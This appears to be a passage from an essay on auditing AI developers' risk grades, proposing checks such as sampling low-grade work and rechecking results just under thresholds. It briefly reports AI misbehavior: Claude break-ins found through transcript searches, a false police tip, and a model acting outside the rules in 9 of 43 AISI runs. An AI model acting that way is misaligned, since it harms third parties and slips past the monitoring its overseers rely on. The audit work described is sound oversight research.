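Most of these problems surfaced through an alarm, a search after an incident or a long outside investigation. An auditor could look for grading errors before anyone gets hurt, and at lower cost.

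#### Sample the lowest grade

Auditors can miss work that was graded too low because it is among the supposedly harmless projects, and they naturally want to examine the most dangerous ones. To find it, an auditor could regrade a random sample of projects from the lowest grade, using the original records and without seeing the developer's answer. If none of the *n* sampled projects was misgraded, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate in that grade is below 3 ÷ *n*.

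The invented company in the earlier staffing example starts 950 Grade 1 projects every three months. If it checked a sample of 60 and found every grade correct, it could conclude that no more than about 5 percent are wrong, which could still mean nearly 50 projects. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take a sample of 300. At an hour per project, checking 60 would add less than 2 percent to the company's review time.

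The auditor has to sample from all work, including work that supposedly could not have caused the problem. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and Anthropic noticed only when gathering transcripts for METR. The missed set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

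Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic published this result on September 9, 19 days before it discovered the false police tip. A search designed to find break-ins can easily miss a lie on a web form, so an auditor should also read some transcripts that no filter has selected.

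#### Compare predictions with behavior

The illustrative scheme requires teams to record in advance the results they expect. If they do, an auditor can check how often the model did something other than what they expected, and whether anyone changed the grade as a result.

This check has to continue after a model is released to staff. Before letting its employees use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in so little time. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual rollouts, live monitoring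 and repeated authorization.

A few closely watched trial runs can still reveal a lot. Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 percent. At that rate, five trial runs would have had a 69 percent chance of showing this at least once, and ten would have had a 90 percent chance. The true chances were probably somewhat lower because the runs were not independent. Some models found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

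#### Count regrades in each direction

Grade adjustments that only go down are as much a warning sign at an AI developer as at a DOE site, so an auditor should count how many grades went up and how many went down. The two counts need not match, because the illustrative scheme puts unfamiliar methods in Grade 3 until the team shows that they are safe, which should produce many reductions. But if a developer's models improve every few months and its grades never rise, the developer should explain why.

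By this measure Anthropic's August report looks fairly good, since it raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But it also changed the definitions of two thresholds, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. A count of regrades would miss this, because the developer changes the threshold instead of the model's grade. For each revised threshold, the auditor should grade the same models under both the old and new wording and list every grade that differs.

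#### Look just under the line

A result just below a threshold is worth rechecking, especially when the developer chose how to measure it. An auditor could list the projects up to, say, 10 percent below a threshold and compare their number with the number just above it. A cluster below the threshold may be innocent, since teams sensibly plan work to stay within limits, or it may mean that people stopped measuring once they had the answer they wanted.

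The auditor should then ask how uncertain each result is. An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below a threshold of 2, and METR's interval for its own estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, with more of it above the threshold than below. When the uncertainty is that much larger than the gap, the measurement cannot justify the lower grade. The auditor could recommend the higher grade until the developer has better evidence.
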